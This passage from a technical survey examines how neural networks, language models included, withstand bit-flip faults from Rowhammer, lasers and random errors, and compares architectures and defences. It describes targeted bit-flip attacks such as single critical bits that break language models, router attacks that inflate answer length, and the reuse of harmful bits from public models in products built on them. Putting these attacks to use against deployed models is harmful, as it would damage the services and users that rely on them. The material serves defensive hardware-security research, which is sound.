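An attacker who knew about the protection would aim at other layers, so it would prevent less than 73% of the damage. Yao and colleagues tested this on a smaller scale. They ran their search on VGG-16, marked the bits it chose as protected, and repeated the process for ten rounds. The attack remained about as effective because the network had so many other vulnerable bits. They propose keeping whole sensitive layers in the processor's cache, where Rowhammer can't reach them, but did not test how many flips an attacker would then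 need in the remaining layers.

*SANAI* protects layers that hold 24.8% of the weights in a ResNet-18, and the network kept 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bit error rate of 6%. Extending the protection to the layers that hold the next most damaging 8% of weights doubled the protected share but brought no gain. The simulated errors landed only in the protected layers, so the experiment shows that the error correction works there but does not test whether the network would survive the same error rate in the other three quarters of its weights.

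How much protecting some layers helps against random faults depends on what share of the harmful faults hit those layers. In the digit classifier tested by Ruospo and colleagues, protecting both convolutional layers would prevent only about 2.4% of harmful faults if every weight were equally likely to be hit. Protecting only the weights would also leave the 32-bit biases exposed in every layer.

Designers can't safely copy a protection plan from one network to another. Ruospo and colleagues warn that each network needs its own analysis, and that even updating its weights could change the results. Designers would therefore need to measure again after each update to confirm that the device still protects the right layers.

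## Do activation functions, normalisation and training settings matter?

The choice of activation function makes a large difference in floating-point networks, where a single bit flip can produce an enormous error. Quantisation limits the size of these errors, so the choice probably matters less in an 8-bit network. Dropout, batch normalisation and weight initialisation have had small or inconsistent effects. Limiting the size of the weights during training has clearly helped 8-bit networks withstand random flips.

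### What happens to a large error

Suppose a neuron's correct sum is 2 and a fault adds either 1,000 or −1,000. The table below shows the output of four activation functions for each faulty sum. PReLU is a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative sums by a learned slope, here 0.25, instead of setting them to 0. ReLU6 is ReLU with its output capped at 6.

| Function | Correct output | Output after +1,000 | Output after −1,000 |
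|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1,002 | 0 |
| PReLU | 2 | 1,002 | −249.5 |
| Sigmoid | 0.88 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Unlike ReLU, PReLU also passes on a quarter of the negative error, while sigmoid and ReLU6 cap errors in both directions.

Bacellar and colleagues calculate the average effect for ReLU. If the correct sum y is positive and the error ξ has probability density f, the mean squared error of the output is

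∫ ξ² f(ξ) dξ (over all ξ > −y) + y² · P(ξ ≤ −y)

With y = 2 and equal chances of +1,000 and −1,000, this comes to about 500,000, half the value without an activation function. The same calculation gives 10 for ReLU6 and 0.4 for the sigmoid. The ReLU6 and sigmoid figures are not directly comparable, because a sigmoid's normal outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the next layer's weights have adapted to that range.

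### Passing negative errors and capping positive ones

In 2019, Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with PReLU in a digit classifier with 21,840 parameters. This added only three parameters, but the share of vulnerable parameters rose from 50.2% to 99.2%. PReLU lets through to the next layer the huge negative sums that ReLU sets to 0. The comparison involves only one pair of networks, but none of the other 18 networks in the study exceeded 51%, so ordinary variation between training runs is very unlikely to explain the increase.

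ReLU does not protect every layer. In LeNet-5, negative weights in the first and last layers were also vulnerable. Hong and colleagues suggest that a fault in the first layer acts like a corrupted image. The last layer feeds softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities without setting negative scores to zero. If a fault gives a class a huge negative score, the network never predicts that class, and a ten-class network loses about a tenth of its accuracy.

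Capping positive errors as well made the digit classifier much more robust. When Hong and colleagues trained it with ReLU6, only 1.4% of its parameters were vulnerable. With tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the figure was 2.3%. Switching a trained network to ReLU6 without retraining worked almost as well, leaving about 2.5% of parameters vulnerable.

One study compared ReLU6's fixed cap on activations with a separate cap for each layer, set to the largest activation that layer produced on undamaged images. The comparison used two larger ImageNet networks, without retraining either.

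| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ReLU | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | ReLU6 | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | ReLU with layer caps | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | ReLU6 | 38.6% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | ReLU with layer caps | 64.3% | 12.1% |

A fixed cap of 6 cut off normal activations and greatly reduced accuracy, whereas the layer caps did not reduce it. The layer caps made a random bit flip about nine times less likely to do serious harm in AlexNet and about three times less likely in VGG16. They offer little protection against an attacker who can choose the bit, since 12.1% of VGG16's parameters, almost 17 million, are still weak points. No cap applies to the final class scores, but VGG16's last layer holds only about 4 million parameters, so most of the remaining weak points must be in other layers.

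Small networks with fixed-point weights also did best with a bounded function, the sigmoid. In Ren's 2024 simulations, flipping an important bit of a single weight caused no visible loss of accuracy in the sigmoid version of the spine classifier and a loss below 0.2 percentage points in the tumour classifier. Versions with ReLU, tanh or no non-linear function lost more. Ren averaged the results over ten random seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the sigmoid networks were less accurate to begin with, so they may have had less accuracy to lose.

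### Three versions of an embedded network

The most detailed comparison for embedded use comes from Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*. They trained a U-Net for driving scenes in three versions, with ReLU, sigmoid and hard sigmoid. Hard sigmoid replaces the S-curve with straight lines, which are cheaper to compute:

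hard sigmoid(x) = 0 for x ≤ −3, x/6 + 0.5 for −3 < x < 3, and 1 for x ≥ 3

Each version has 31.14 million parameters before compression. The researchers flipped single bits, up to 1,550 per layer, and measured the share of pixels whose label changed. They then pruned each network, quantised it to 8-bit weights and 32-bit biases, and repeated the tests.

| Mean share of pixels changed | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
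|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 4.21% | 2.55% | 2.30% |
| Pruned | 6.16% | 2.87% | 3.36% |
| Pruned and quantised | 0.76% | 0.14% | 0.24% |
| Pruned and quantised, non-zero error rates only | 28.23% | 7.79% | 10.93% |

The bounded versions did better at every stage. In full precision, their advantage was less than twofold and was measured on one network per activation function, so part of it could be ordinary variation between training runs. These results are also averages, and the damage varied widely from flip to flip. In the full-precision ReLU version, most flips did almost nothing and a few ruined the image, so the standard deviation was 16.91 points.

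Most of the damage came from flips that set the top exponent bit. In a parameter with a magnitude between 1 and 2, this flip produces infinity or NaN. A bounded function can cap an infinite sum but generally not a NaN. In the sigmoid version, flips of this bit changed 17.85% of pixels on average, and 14.48% of parameters were in the range that leads to infinity or NaN. The corresponding figures were 15.02% and 11.42% for hard sigmoid, and 35.45% and 8.12% for ReLU. If a flip in any of those parameters changes every pixel, they explain most of the damage in the bounded versions but less than a quarter of it in the ReLU version. Bounded functions therefore seem to remove most of the harm from huge finite values.

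Some lower exponent bits were also sensitive, depending on the weights in the layer. For example, flipping bit 26 from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 256. In the second layer of the ReLU version, 97% of the parameters had a 0 in that bit, and the error rate there was noticeably higher.

The bounded functions did not protect the last layer, whose scores do not pass through them. Flipping the top exponent bit of one of its six biases mislabelled about 34% of pixels with ReLU, 53% with hard sigmoid and 70% with sigmoid. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues again attribute the damage to the signs of the biases, three of which were positive with ReLU, four with hard sigmoid and five with sigmoid.

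Pruning made flips more harmful in all three versions. The mean rose by almost half in the ReLU and hard sigmoid versions but by only an eighth in the sigmoid version, which had lost the smallest share of its operations.

The networks with bounded functions were more robust than those with ReLU, but less accurate and slower. Training took 1,000 passes through the data with the bounded functions and 200 with ReLU. The next table gives results on a small embedded board with an FPGA. The overlap score measures how closely the predicted regions match the true ones, and 100 is a perfect match.

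| Result on the board | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap score | 94.47 | 90.67 | 91.80 |
| Images per second | 22.68 | 0.59 | 19.83 |
| Energy per image | 0.29 J | 9.73 J | 0.35 J |

The board's accelerator cannot compute a sigmoid, so the sigmoid version ran about 38 times slower than the ReLU one. Hard sigmoid reduced speed by about an eighth and overlap by 2.7 points, which makes it the more practical of the two bounded functions. The fault tests used 32-bit biases, but the deployed networks used 8-bit ones, so the error rates do not exactly match the networks that ran on the board.

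### When the fault hits the function's own code

A bounded function can fail differently from ReLU if the processor skips part of its calculation. In the 2018 laser experiments by Breier and colleagues, a skipped instruction set a ReLU neuron's output to 0 but affected the other functions differently.

The sigmoid code calculated 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A fault that skipped the negation of x left 1/(1 + e^x), so an output of y became 1 − y. The tanh code calculated 2/(1 + e^(−2x)) − 1, and the same kind of skip turned y into −y. Faults in softmax produced invalid values or no output, never a usable wrong answer.

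These results depend on how the programmer wrote each function. For example, if ReLU code first copies the sum to the output and then overwrites negative values with 0, skipping the second step would let negative sums through. A program that looks up the sigmoid in a stored table might have no negation to skip.

Breier and colleagues then simulated the same faults in digit classifiers whose last hidden layer had between 15 and 80 neurons. To make a classifier mislabel more than half of the images, an attacker had to disturb at least half of that layer's neurons if they used sigmoid or tanh, and at least three quarters if they used ReLU. A ReLU neuron often outputs 0 already, so forcing it to 0 often changes nothing, whereas replacing a sigmoid output y with 1 − y changes it unless y is 0.5. ReLU was therefore the hardest to attack by skipping instructions, although it is the weakest of the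 three against large errors in weights.

In a 2019 follow-up, *Experimental Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Resistance Against Fault Injection Attacks*, Hou, Breier and colleagues compared several attack strategies on the same four functions and again caused misclassification through faults in hidden layers.

### Dropout and batch normalisation

Hong and colleagues expected dropout and batch normalisation to make networks more robust, because both tend to keep weights small. The table shows the share of vulnerable parameters in three floating-point networks.

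| Network | Neither | Dropout | Dropout and batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 50.2% | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| LeNet-5 | 46.8% | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 46.8% | 40.5% | 46.0% |

The largest reduction was 6.3 percentage points, and in two of the three networks the version with both techniques was slightly more vulnerable than the version with neither. Hong and colleagues did not retrain the networks repeatedly, so none of these differences is clearly larger than the normal variation between training runs.

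The weights in the CIFAR-10 classifier became smaller, but this gives little protection against bit flips in the exponent, which can make even a small weight enormous.

The effect of dropout may also depend on the type of fault. Ren found that 20% dropout made small fixed-point networks more vulnerable to bit flips, whereas earlier work found that dropout helps networks tolerate lost neurons. Dropout trains a network to cope with missing values, but a flipped bit usually produces a wrong value instead. Ren also found no benefit from L2 regularisation, a training penalty on large weights. In Ren's fixed-point format, flipping a given bit always changes a value by the same amount, so smaller weights do not reduce the error.

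Batch normalisation adds parameters of its own, and they differ in sensitivity. For each channel, it calculates

output = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the running mean and variance recorded during training, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and ε is a small constant. Hong and colleagues report that flips in the running means and variances did negligible damage. The formula partly explains this for the variance, because an enormous σ² shrinks the first term to almost 0 and leaves the channel constant, much like deleting it. The result is harder to explain for the mean, since a hugely negative μ should push the channel up just as a faulty bias does.

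Batch normalisation's scale, γ, was the most sensitive type of parameter in the full-precision U-Nets that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested. Its values are usually close to 1, and those between 1 and 2 become infinity or NaN when the top exponent bit flips. The risk from batch normalisation therefore depends on which of its values the fault hits.

### Learning rate and starting weights

In 2022, Hector and colleagues trained three 8-bit networks at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, then attacked them using the standard search for which bits to flip. For the fully connected digit classifier, the number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to chance differed by about 45 between the two rates. For VGG-11, the attack needed almost 20 more flips at the lower rate to reduce accuracy to 20%, but the rate made no difference for targets above 40%. For ResNet-20, the learning rate had no visible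 effect at any target.

The change in the fully connected network is probably real, because the learning rate also changed which layers the search attacked. The VGG-11 result is less certain because the learning rate may not be the only cause. Hector and colleagues trained that network for 25 epochs at the lower rate and 40 at the higher one. The difference of 20 flips is still larger than the gap of about six flips between VGG-11's training runs at 25% accuracy.

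They also drew the starting weights from normal and uniform distributions, with and without a scaling rule that keeps the variance equal across layers. The choice made no significant difference to the two convolutional networks, and it changed the count for the fully connected one by at most 10 flips, with uniform weights doing best. The particular random draw can matter far more than the distribution, since ResNet-20s with starting weights drawn from the same distribution differed almost fourfold.

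### What still helps after quantisation

Range limits gave no benefit against bias faults in tests by Abumandour and colleagues because an 8-bit network already caps its activations. But in the pruned and quantised U-Nets, the mean error was still over five times as high with ReLU as with sigmoid, and about three times as high as with hard sigmoid.

Pruning may explain part of this gap. The compressed ReLU network had 0.32 million parameters, compared with 1.38 million for sigmoid and 1.47 million for hard sigmoid, so it had less redundancy. The maximum value an activation can take could also matter. The 8-bit range after a ReLU layer must cover the largest activation in the layer, so a fault can push a channel with small activations far above its usual values. A sigmoid channel can only rise to 1, which may be close to its normal output. No experiment has separated these explanations, so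 the benefit of bounded functions in quantised networks is plausible but not established.

Quantisation also changes the risk from batch normalisation. Software such as TensorFlow Lite usually merges the normalisation into the preceding convolution, as Abumandour and colleagues note. Each weight w and the bias b then become

w′ = γw / √(σ² + ε), and b′ = β + γ(b − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

The device no longer stores γ as a separate floating-point number, so the exponent flips that were so harmful in the U-Net can't occur. The merged bias, a 32-bit integer, is still exposed to faults.

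Weight clipping, which keeps every weight between −w_max and w_max throughout training, has made 8-bit networks more robust to random bit flips. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) tested it on CIFAR-10 with random flips in 1% of the bits. The share of wrong answers fell from 32.05% without clipping to 13.18% with w_max = 0.15 and 7.18% with w_max = 0.05. When no bits were flipped, a w_max of 0.15 did not affect accuracy, but lower limits gradually reduced it.

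Smaller weights alone do not explain why clipping improves robustness. Halving every weight in a layer also halves the quantisation step and the errors from bit flips, so the errors stay the same size relative to the signal. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness (2021)* found that clipping at 0.1 made the network more robust even though it increased the average relative error in the weights. It attributes the benefit to a conflict during training between the loss function, which rewards confident predictions and therefore large class scores, and clipping, which makes large scores harder to produce. The network presumably has to build these scores from many small contributions, so no single weight matters very much.

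## Do Transformers and logic-based networks respond differently?

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, usually survive millions of random bit flips in their 8-bit weights, but a single flip in the wrong weight can ruin them. The critical weights that researchers have traced all multiply unusually large activations. Networks built from lookup tables have no numerical weights and tolerate far more random damage than convolutional networks on the same small tasks. Nobody has yet built a large Transformer entirely from lookup tables.

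### How errors travel through a Transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of activations. Each position in the list is a channel, and OPT-125M, a small model from 2022, has 768 of them. The lists pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step scores how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages information from those tokens accordingly. Linear layers do most of the remaining work. If X holds the activations, with one row per token, and W holds the weights, a linear layer computes

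Y = XW

The layer uses the same weights for every token, so a wrong weight affects the whole text, much as a wrong kernel weight affects a whole image.

Each block adds its result to a running sum that continues into the next block. In simplified form,

x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(norm(x_l))

where x_l is a token's list of activations entering block l, F_l is the block's calculation and norm is the normalisation step. An error stays in the sum unless a later block happens to cancel it. Normalisation can also make a large error worse. Suppose all 768 channels have size 1 and a fault raises one of them to 1,000. Dividing by the root mean square, about 36, leaves the faulty channel at 28 and shrinks the others to 0.03, so the block receives almost none of their information.

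A language model generates one token at a time and adds each to its input, so one wrong token can affect the rest of the answer even after the fault that caused it has gone. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected one transient fault at a time into three language models across 13 tasks. Faults did more harm while a model was processing the prompt or generating its first token than they did later. The model stores intermediate results from processing the prompt and reuses them for every later token, so errors in those results can also persist.

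Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results. This could catch a transient error but, like DeepDyve's repeated calculation, would not correct a fault in a stored weight.

### Single critical bits

*SBFA* reports a search for single damaging bit flips in seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers tested each model on multiple-choice exam questions and on judging whether a film review is positive. In BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, flipping a single bit pushed every model below chance accuracy on both tasks. The search found between 7 and 62 such bits for each combination of model and task.

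The search considered only flips that kept the weight within its layer's normal range. The damage therefore did not require an enormous weight, unlike most of the damage in the floating-point image classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested. Accuracy usually fell to zero, well below chance, which suggests that the models no longer gave usable answers. Some attacks may instead have caused a numerical error that stopped the program.

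Integer weights had fewer critical bits. When the attack could reach only the 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of the 14 combinations, and in nine of those the search found only one or two bits that worked. Gemma3-12B was the most resistant, needing five flips on one task and seven on the other. These figures come from 100 test examples and the best of three runs, so they show what an attacker might achieve rather than a typical result.

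Random flips occasionally hit a critical bit too. *Rotated Robustness* flipped bits in the 8-bit linear layers of OPT-125M at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 204,000 flips per trial. The model's perplexity, which is e raised to its average loss per token, is normally about 25, meaning that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Perplexity exceeded 100 in 26 of 500 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst, but it stayed close to normal in most of the others.

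The researchers then traced some of the collapses to individual flips, each of which made the model collapse again when replayed alone. If each of the 26 collapses came from a single critical bit, the collapse rate implies that OPT-125M has roughly 180 critical bits among 680 million.

### Why large activations make weights critical

In any weighted sum, the damage from a wrong weight grows with the activation it multiplies. The traced faults in OPT-125M all affected weights that multiply the same channel. That channel's activations reached about 6, while those in neighbouring channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A weight error therefore did about 30 times as much damage to the output as the same error would have done in a neighbouring channel.

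Two larger models fit this explanation. In Llama-2-7B, flipping the top bit of one weight raised perplexity from 5 to about 22,000, and in Qwen2.5-7B a similar flip raised it from 6 to 428,000. Both weights multiply the channel with the largest activations in their layer, so an ordinary weight error is magnified, whereas in the released VGG-11 discussed earlier, outlier weights made the weight errors larger.

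A large activation is not enough for a bit flip to cause collapse, however. In the layer traced in OPT-125M, the outlier channel multiplies 3,072 weights, one for each output. At the bit error rate used, about 60% of trials would flip the top bit of at least one of these weights, but only 5.2% of trials collapsed. The network must therefore tolerate such a flip in most of them. The effect presumably also depends on which output the weight feeds and how later blocks use that output.

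The standard search for targeted bit flips did not find the most damaging bits. It needed at least two flips to push perplexity above 100 in each of the eight models tested, although one flip is enough in the three models above. Flip counts for language models are therefore also upper limits on the minimum number of flips needed.

### Spreading the risk by rotation

Rotating the activations can spread an outlier over many channels. For two channels with activations a and b, the rotation produces

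(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

The rotation turns neighboring activations of 8 and 0 into two activations of about 5.7. Repeating this step over n channels divides the outlier's contribution to each by √n. In OPT-125M, the rotation can spread an outlier over 512 channels, which makes its contribution to each about 23 times smaller.

The model's answers stay nearly the same because a matching rotation of the weights cancels the effect. If Q is the matrix that performs the rotation and Qᵀ its transpose, then QQᵀ is the identity matrix and

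XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Developers calculate QᵀW once, before deployment, and store it in 8 bits, but the device has to compute XQ while it runs. *Rotated Robustness* proposes a version that applies more mixing to channels with larger activations.

The table shows how the method performed against random flips at the same bit error rate as before, with 1,000 trials per model. A trial counts as a failure if perplexity exceeds 100.

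| Model | Flips per trial | Failures, original | Failures, rotated | Worst perplexity, original | Worst perplexity, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.9 million | 0.2% | 0% | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 0% | 153 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 0% | 934 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | 0% | 32,500 | 8.4 |

For the first three models, the failure rates alone are weak evidence, because one or two failures in 1,000 trials could easily become none by chance. The much lower worst-case perplexities are better evidence. Size alone also does not determine how fragile a model is. The two largest models received almost the same number of flips, but Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 times and Llama-2-7B failed once.

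Rotation helped against chosen flips as well. The eight original models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, OPT-125M lasted until the 79th flip and Qwen2.5-0.5B until the 99th, and the other six models stayed below the limit for all 100 flips tested. An existing rotation method designed to improve quantisation worked equally well on the five largest models but less well on the three smallest, so which channels get the most mixing seems to matter for small models.

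On a data-centre graphics processor, rotation added at most 0.6% to storage. It slowed prompt reading by 5 to 14% and token generation by 0.5 to 10%. The protection covers only the weights of the linear layers, so attackers could still target the normalisation weights, the scale factors or the token embeddings (the table that turns tokens into activations).

### Vision-language models inherit critical bits

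A vision-language model answers questions about images. Developers usually build one by connecting an image-processing network to an existing language model and training the combination further. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested whether critical bits in the original language model remain critical after this training. They used five search methods to select 64 bits each in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They flipped one bit at a time, first in the language model and then at the same position in three vision-language models built on it.

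The next table covers two of the search methods, the standard one and AttentionBreaker, which other researchers designed for language models. It shows how many of 64 bits cut accuracy by at least half when flipped. Ranges cover the three vision-language models.

| Language model | Search method | Harmful bits, language model | Harmful bits, vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AttentionBreaker | 1 | 64 |
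| Llama-2-7B | Standard | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | AttentionBreaker | 62 | 62 to 63 |
| Mistral-7B | Standard | 44 | 33 to 46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | AttentionBreaker | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Standard | 3 | 5 to 6 |

Most of the harmful bits in Mistral-7B remained harmful after further training, even though such training can change the weights around them. An attacker could therefore find harmful bits in a public language model and flip the same bits in a product built on it.

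The jump from 1 to 64 in the first row probably reflects differences between the tests more than between the models. The language models answered questions with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Llama-2-7B normally scores 47.1%, so a fall to 25% is a relative drop of 0.47, just under the threshold of one half. Mistral-7B starts at 64.1%, so the same fall is a relative drop of 0.61. The vision-language models had to write their own answers, and guessing on such questions scores close to zero. The perplexity results support this explanation, since 61 of the 64 AttentionBreaker flips raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity above 1,000.

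The average drop in accuracy also doesn't show how a model fails. Wang and colleagues recorded the most common answer after each flip. After 60 of the 64 AttentionBreaker flips in Llama-2-7B, at least 90% of the model's preferred outputs were not one of the four options and were often just a line break, which is easy to notice. At least 14 of the flips from the standard search had a subtler effect. The model gave the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions but lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. In Mistral-7B, at least 31 flips halved accuracy without making any single answer dominant, so a monitor that looks only for repeated answers would miss them.

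Gemma-2-2B was the least vulnerable of the three language models, and in the *SBFA* tests Gemma3-12B was also the hardest to break by attacking its 8-bit weights. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in activation outliers partly explain this, but they did not test it.

### Routers in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A small router in each block scores every expert by multiplying the token's activations by the router's weights, and the experts with the highest scores run.

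A fault in a router can therefore change which weights the model uses, as well as add an error to a sum. A small change in a score affects the selection only if it changes which experts rank highest, in which case a different expert processes the token. Routers also make up very little of the model. Based on its standard layer sizes, Mixtral has about one million router weights among its 46.7 billion parameters, or one in 45,000. Random bit flips seldom hit them, but an attacker who can choose which bits to flip may target them.

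Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, found that models rely disproportionately on certain experts when they are about to end an answer. In simulations, bit flips in the routers made the models select those experts less often, and many answers became much longer. On a news-sorting task, Mixtral's answers grew to about 26 times their normal length on average, while accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 80.0%. An accuracy test would barely detect this attack, although it makes the model much more expensive to run. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, one version of the attack lowered accuracy on the same task from 81% to 16%. Lin and colleagues did not demonstrate the attack on physical hardware.

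Huang and colleagues report that mixture-of-experts models can partly correct random errors on their own. The two findings are compatible because a random error usually lands in one of the many experts and rarely in the router.

### Networks made of lookup tables

A lookup-table network replaces each neuron with a small table of stored bits. A table with K binary inputs holds 2^K bits, one for each combination of inputs, and outputs the bit that matches the current combination. A two-input table can act as any two-input logic gate. For example, the table 0, 0, 0, 1 is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Each table's output becomes an input to tables in the next layer. The network predicts the class whose tables in the final layer output the most 1s.

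A bit flip in a six-input lookup table changes the output for only one of the 64 input combinations, and it can only switch that output between 0 and 1. By contrast, a bit flip in an ordinary weight changes the neuron's sum whenever the corresponding input is not 0.

Bacellar and colleagues compared a lookup-table network with ordinary networks in seven formats, from FP32 to binary weights. The four tasks were recognising digits, clothing and spoken keywords, and detecting faulty machines by their sound. They flipped random bits at the same error rates in each network, with about 100 trials at each rate. The floating-point networks began to collapse at a bit error rate of about 10⁻⁵, while the binary ones remained usable up to about 10⁻³. At 10⁻³, the FP32 and FP16 networks lost about 62% accuracy on average, and the lookup-table network lost almost none.

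At higher error rates, the lookup-table network was compared with standard convolutional networks. The floating-point versions were at chance accuracy when 1% of their bits were wrong, and the binary version reached chance at a slightly higher error rate. The lookup-table network lost about 2% accuracy with 10% of its bits flipped and 8% with 20% flipped. It reached chance accuracy when 50% of its bits were wrong, at which point the tables hold no information.

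The networks differ greatly in size, so the same bit error rate produces far more flips in the larger one. For digits, the FP32 network is 795 KiB and the lookup-table network is 6 KiB. Flipping a tenth of the smaller network's bits takes about 4,900 flips. The same number of flips in the FP32 network gives a bit error rate of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, close to the rate at which floating-point networks had lost most of their accuracy. The lookup-table network therefore seems to have a large advantage at equal flip counts too.

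The experiments do not show which feature produces this advantage. Lookup-table networks combine one-bit storage, outputs limited to 0 or 1, few inputs per unit and few layers. Bacellar and colleagues varied such features separately in ordinary networks. Shallower networks lost less accuracy, step-like activation functions did better than ReLU, and networks with at least 90% of their weights removed did better than dense ones of the same stored size.

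Networks with an even number of layers recover part of their accuracy when every bit in their lookup tables is flipped. The first layer outputs the opposite of each correct bit, so the second layer looks up the opposite combination in a table whose contents are also flipped. Trained tables often store opposite values for opposite combinations, and in those cases the two flips cancel.

Logic-based networks give up some clean accuracy for this resilience, though Bacellar and colleagues describe the loss as small. The larger drawback is that current methods cannot yet replace a whole large convolutional network or Transformer, although hybrid designs use lookup tables in parts of a vision Transformer.

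Bacellar and colleagues also tested only independent random flips. An attacker who chose which bits to flip could target the tables that decide the final vote, and a magnetic pulse that sets whole bytes to 1 would change many neighbouring table entries in the same direction.

### What carries over to embedded Transformers

Bit position matters in transformers, as it does in convolutional networks. Huang and colleagues found that flips in certain exponent bits cause most of the severe damage in 16-bit floating-point language models. In *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults*, Baradaran and Baradaran (2025) replaced each parameter's lowest bit with a parity bit, which reveals when another bit has flipped. The networks stayed accurate without the lowest bit, and the method made their parameters up to 1,000 times as robust.

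Weight size is a less reliable guide to which bit flips do harm in language models. Wang and colleagues tested the simplest version of Galil and colleagues' method, which flips the signs of the largest weights, and only one of the 192 selected bits cut accuracy by a tenth or more. A version that also considers activations found more harmful bits in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which fits the evidence that a weight's importance depends on what it multiplies.

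The evidence on early layers is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that the early blocks of a Transformer can correct some transient errors, whereas early layers are often the most sensitive part of a convolutional network. But the three critical weights traced in OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were all in the second or third block. Early blocks may tolerate most errors but still contain a few weights that can make the model fail if corrupted. Huang and colleagues also found that layers with fewer outputs than inputs amplify errors, consistent with the theoretical warning about narrow layers.

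There is much less evidence on embedded Transformers. Even OPT-125M needs about 81 MiB for its 8-bit linear layers, over 150 times the flash memory of the microcontroller that Gaine and colleagues attacked. The rotation experiments also kept activations in 16-bit formats, while small devices often use 8-bit ones. If a layer used a single 8-bit scale, an outlier of 6 would make each step about 0.05, leaving only about four steps on either side of zero for channels that stay within ±0.2. Designers would therefore have a reason to suppress outliers even without an attacker. Rotations already do this in low-precision language models, so an embedded Transformer that uses them might gain some protection against bit flips with no extra overhead, but these studies did not test one.

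## Do the findings hold on physical embedded devices?

Simulated faults agree closely with laser experiments on small microcontrollers if researchers simulate the kind of fault the chip allows. Most comparisons between architectures instead simulate lasting flips of any bit in either direction, and researchers have repeated few of them on embedded hardware.

### Which faults flash memory allows

Researchers who simulate chosen bit flips usually assume that the attacker can change any parameter bit, in either direction, and that the change persists for every later image. An attacker targeting a microcontroller's flash memory can be more limited. For their 2021 overview, Dumont and colleagues aimed a laser at the flash of a 32-bit microcontroller while the chip read a test word. They could repeatedly set single bits to 1 but never managed to clear a bit to 0. The chip was not running a network,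 so the experiment established a fault model but did not measure accuracy loss.

Weight reuse makes convolutional layers more sensitive to faults, but this effect may be much smaller when a fault corrupts a single read and leaves the stored weight intact. In the simple convolution program that Gaine and colleagues describe, the processor fetches the weight again at every position in the image, so one faulty read corrupts only one product. If a program instead fetched the weight once and kept it in a register, it would use the faulty value at every position.

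### How a bit-set fault changes the ranking of weights

A fault that can only set bits to 1 threatens positive weights much more than negative ones. Setting the top bit lowers a positive 8-bit weight by 128 but leaves a negative one unchanged. Small negative weights are barely exposed because all their high bits are already 1. For example, −5 is 11111011 in binary, and setting its only 0 to 1 changes the weight to −1.

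Suppose two weights feed the same neuron. One is 5 and multiplies an activation of 20, and the other is −5 and multiplies an activation of 100. The table shows how far the worst single fault in each weight could shift the neuron's sum.

| Weight | Activation | Worst bit flip | Worst bit-set fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 128 × 20 = 2,560 | 128 × 20 = 2,560 |
| −5 | 100 | 128 × 100 = 12,800 | 4 × 100 = 400 |

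An attacker who can flip bits would choose the negative weight, where a fault does five times as much damage, but one limited to bit-set faults would choose the positive weight.

The direction of the error also affects the damage. If the activations come from ReLU, they are never negative, so setting a weight's top bit can only lower the neuron's sum. In a hidden layer, the neuron's own ReLU limits the damage because its output can't fall below 0. Setting one of the other bits can raise the weight, but by at most 64 steps.

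Every bit-set fault is also a possible bit flip, so an attacker limited to bit-set faults needs at least as many faults as one who can flip bits both ways. Two networks that take the same number of bit flips to attack could take different numbers of bit-set faults if one has a larger number of positive weights in important places.

### Laser faults in running networks

In 2023, Dumont and colleagues tested this fault model on small fully connected networks running on a 32-bit microcontroller. One network had four hidden neurons and identified three species of iris from four measurements with 96% accuracy. Another had ten hidden neurons and 620 parameters, and recognised handwritten digits, each compressed to 50 input values, with 92% accuracy. Both used ReLU and 8-bit weights with a power-of-two scale factor.

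The researchers first triggered the laser at every weight read. In the iris network, as few as five bit-set faults reduced accuracy to 30%, about what guessing would achieve. In the digit network, the largest accuracy loss was 65.5%, after 25 bit-set faults. A few faults slightly improved its accuracy.

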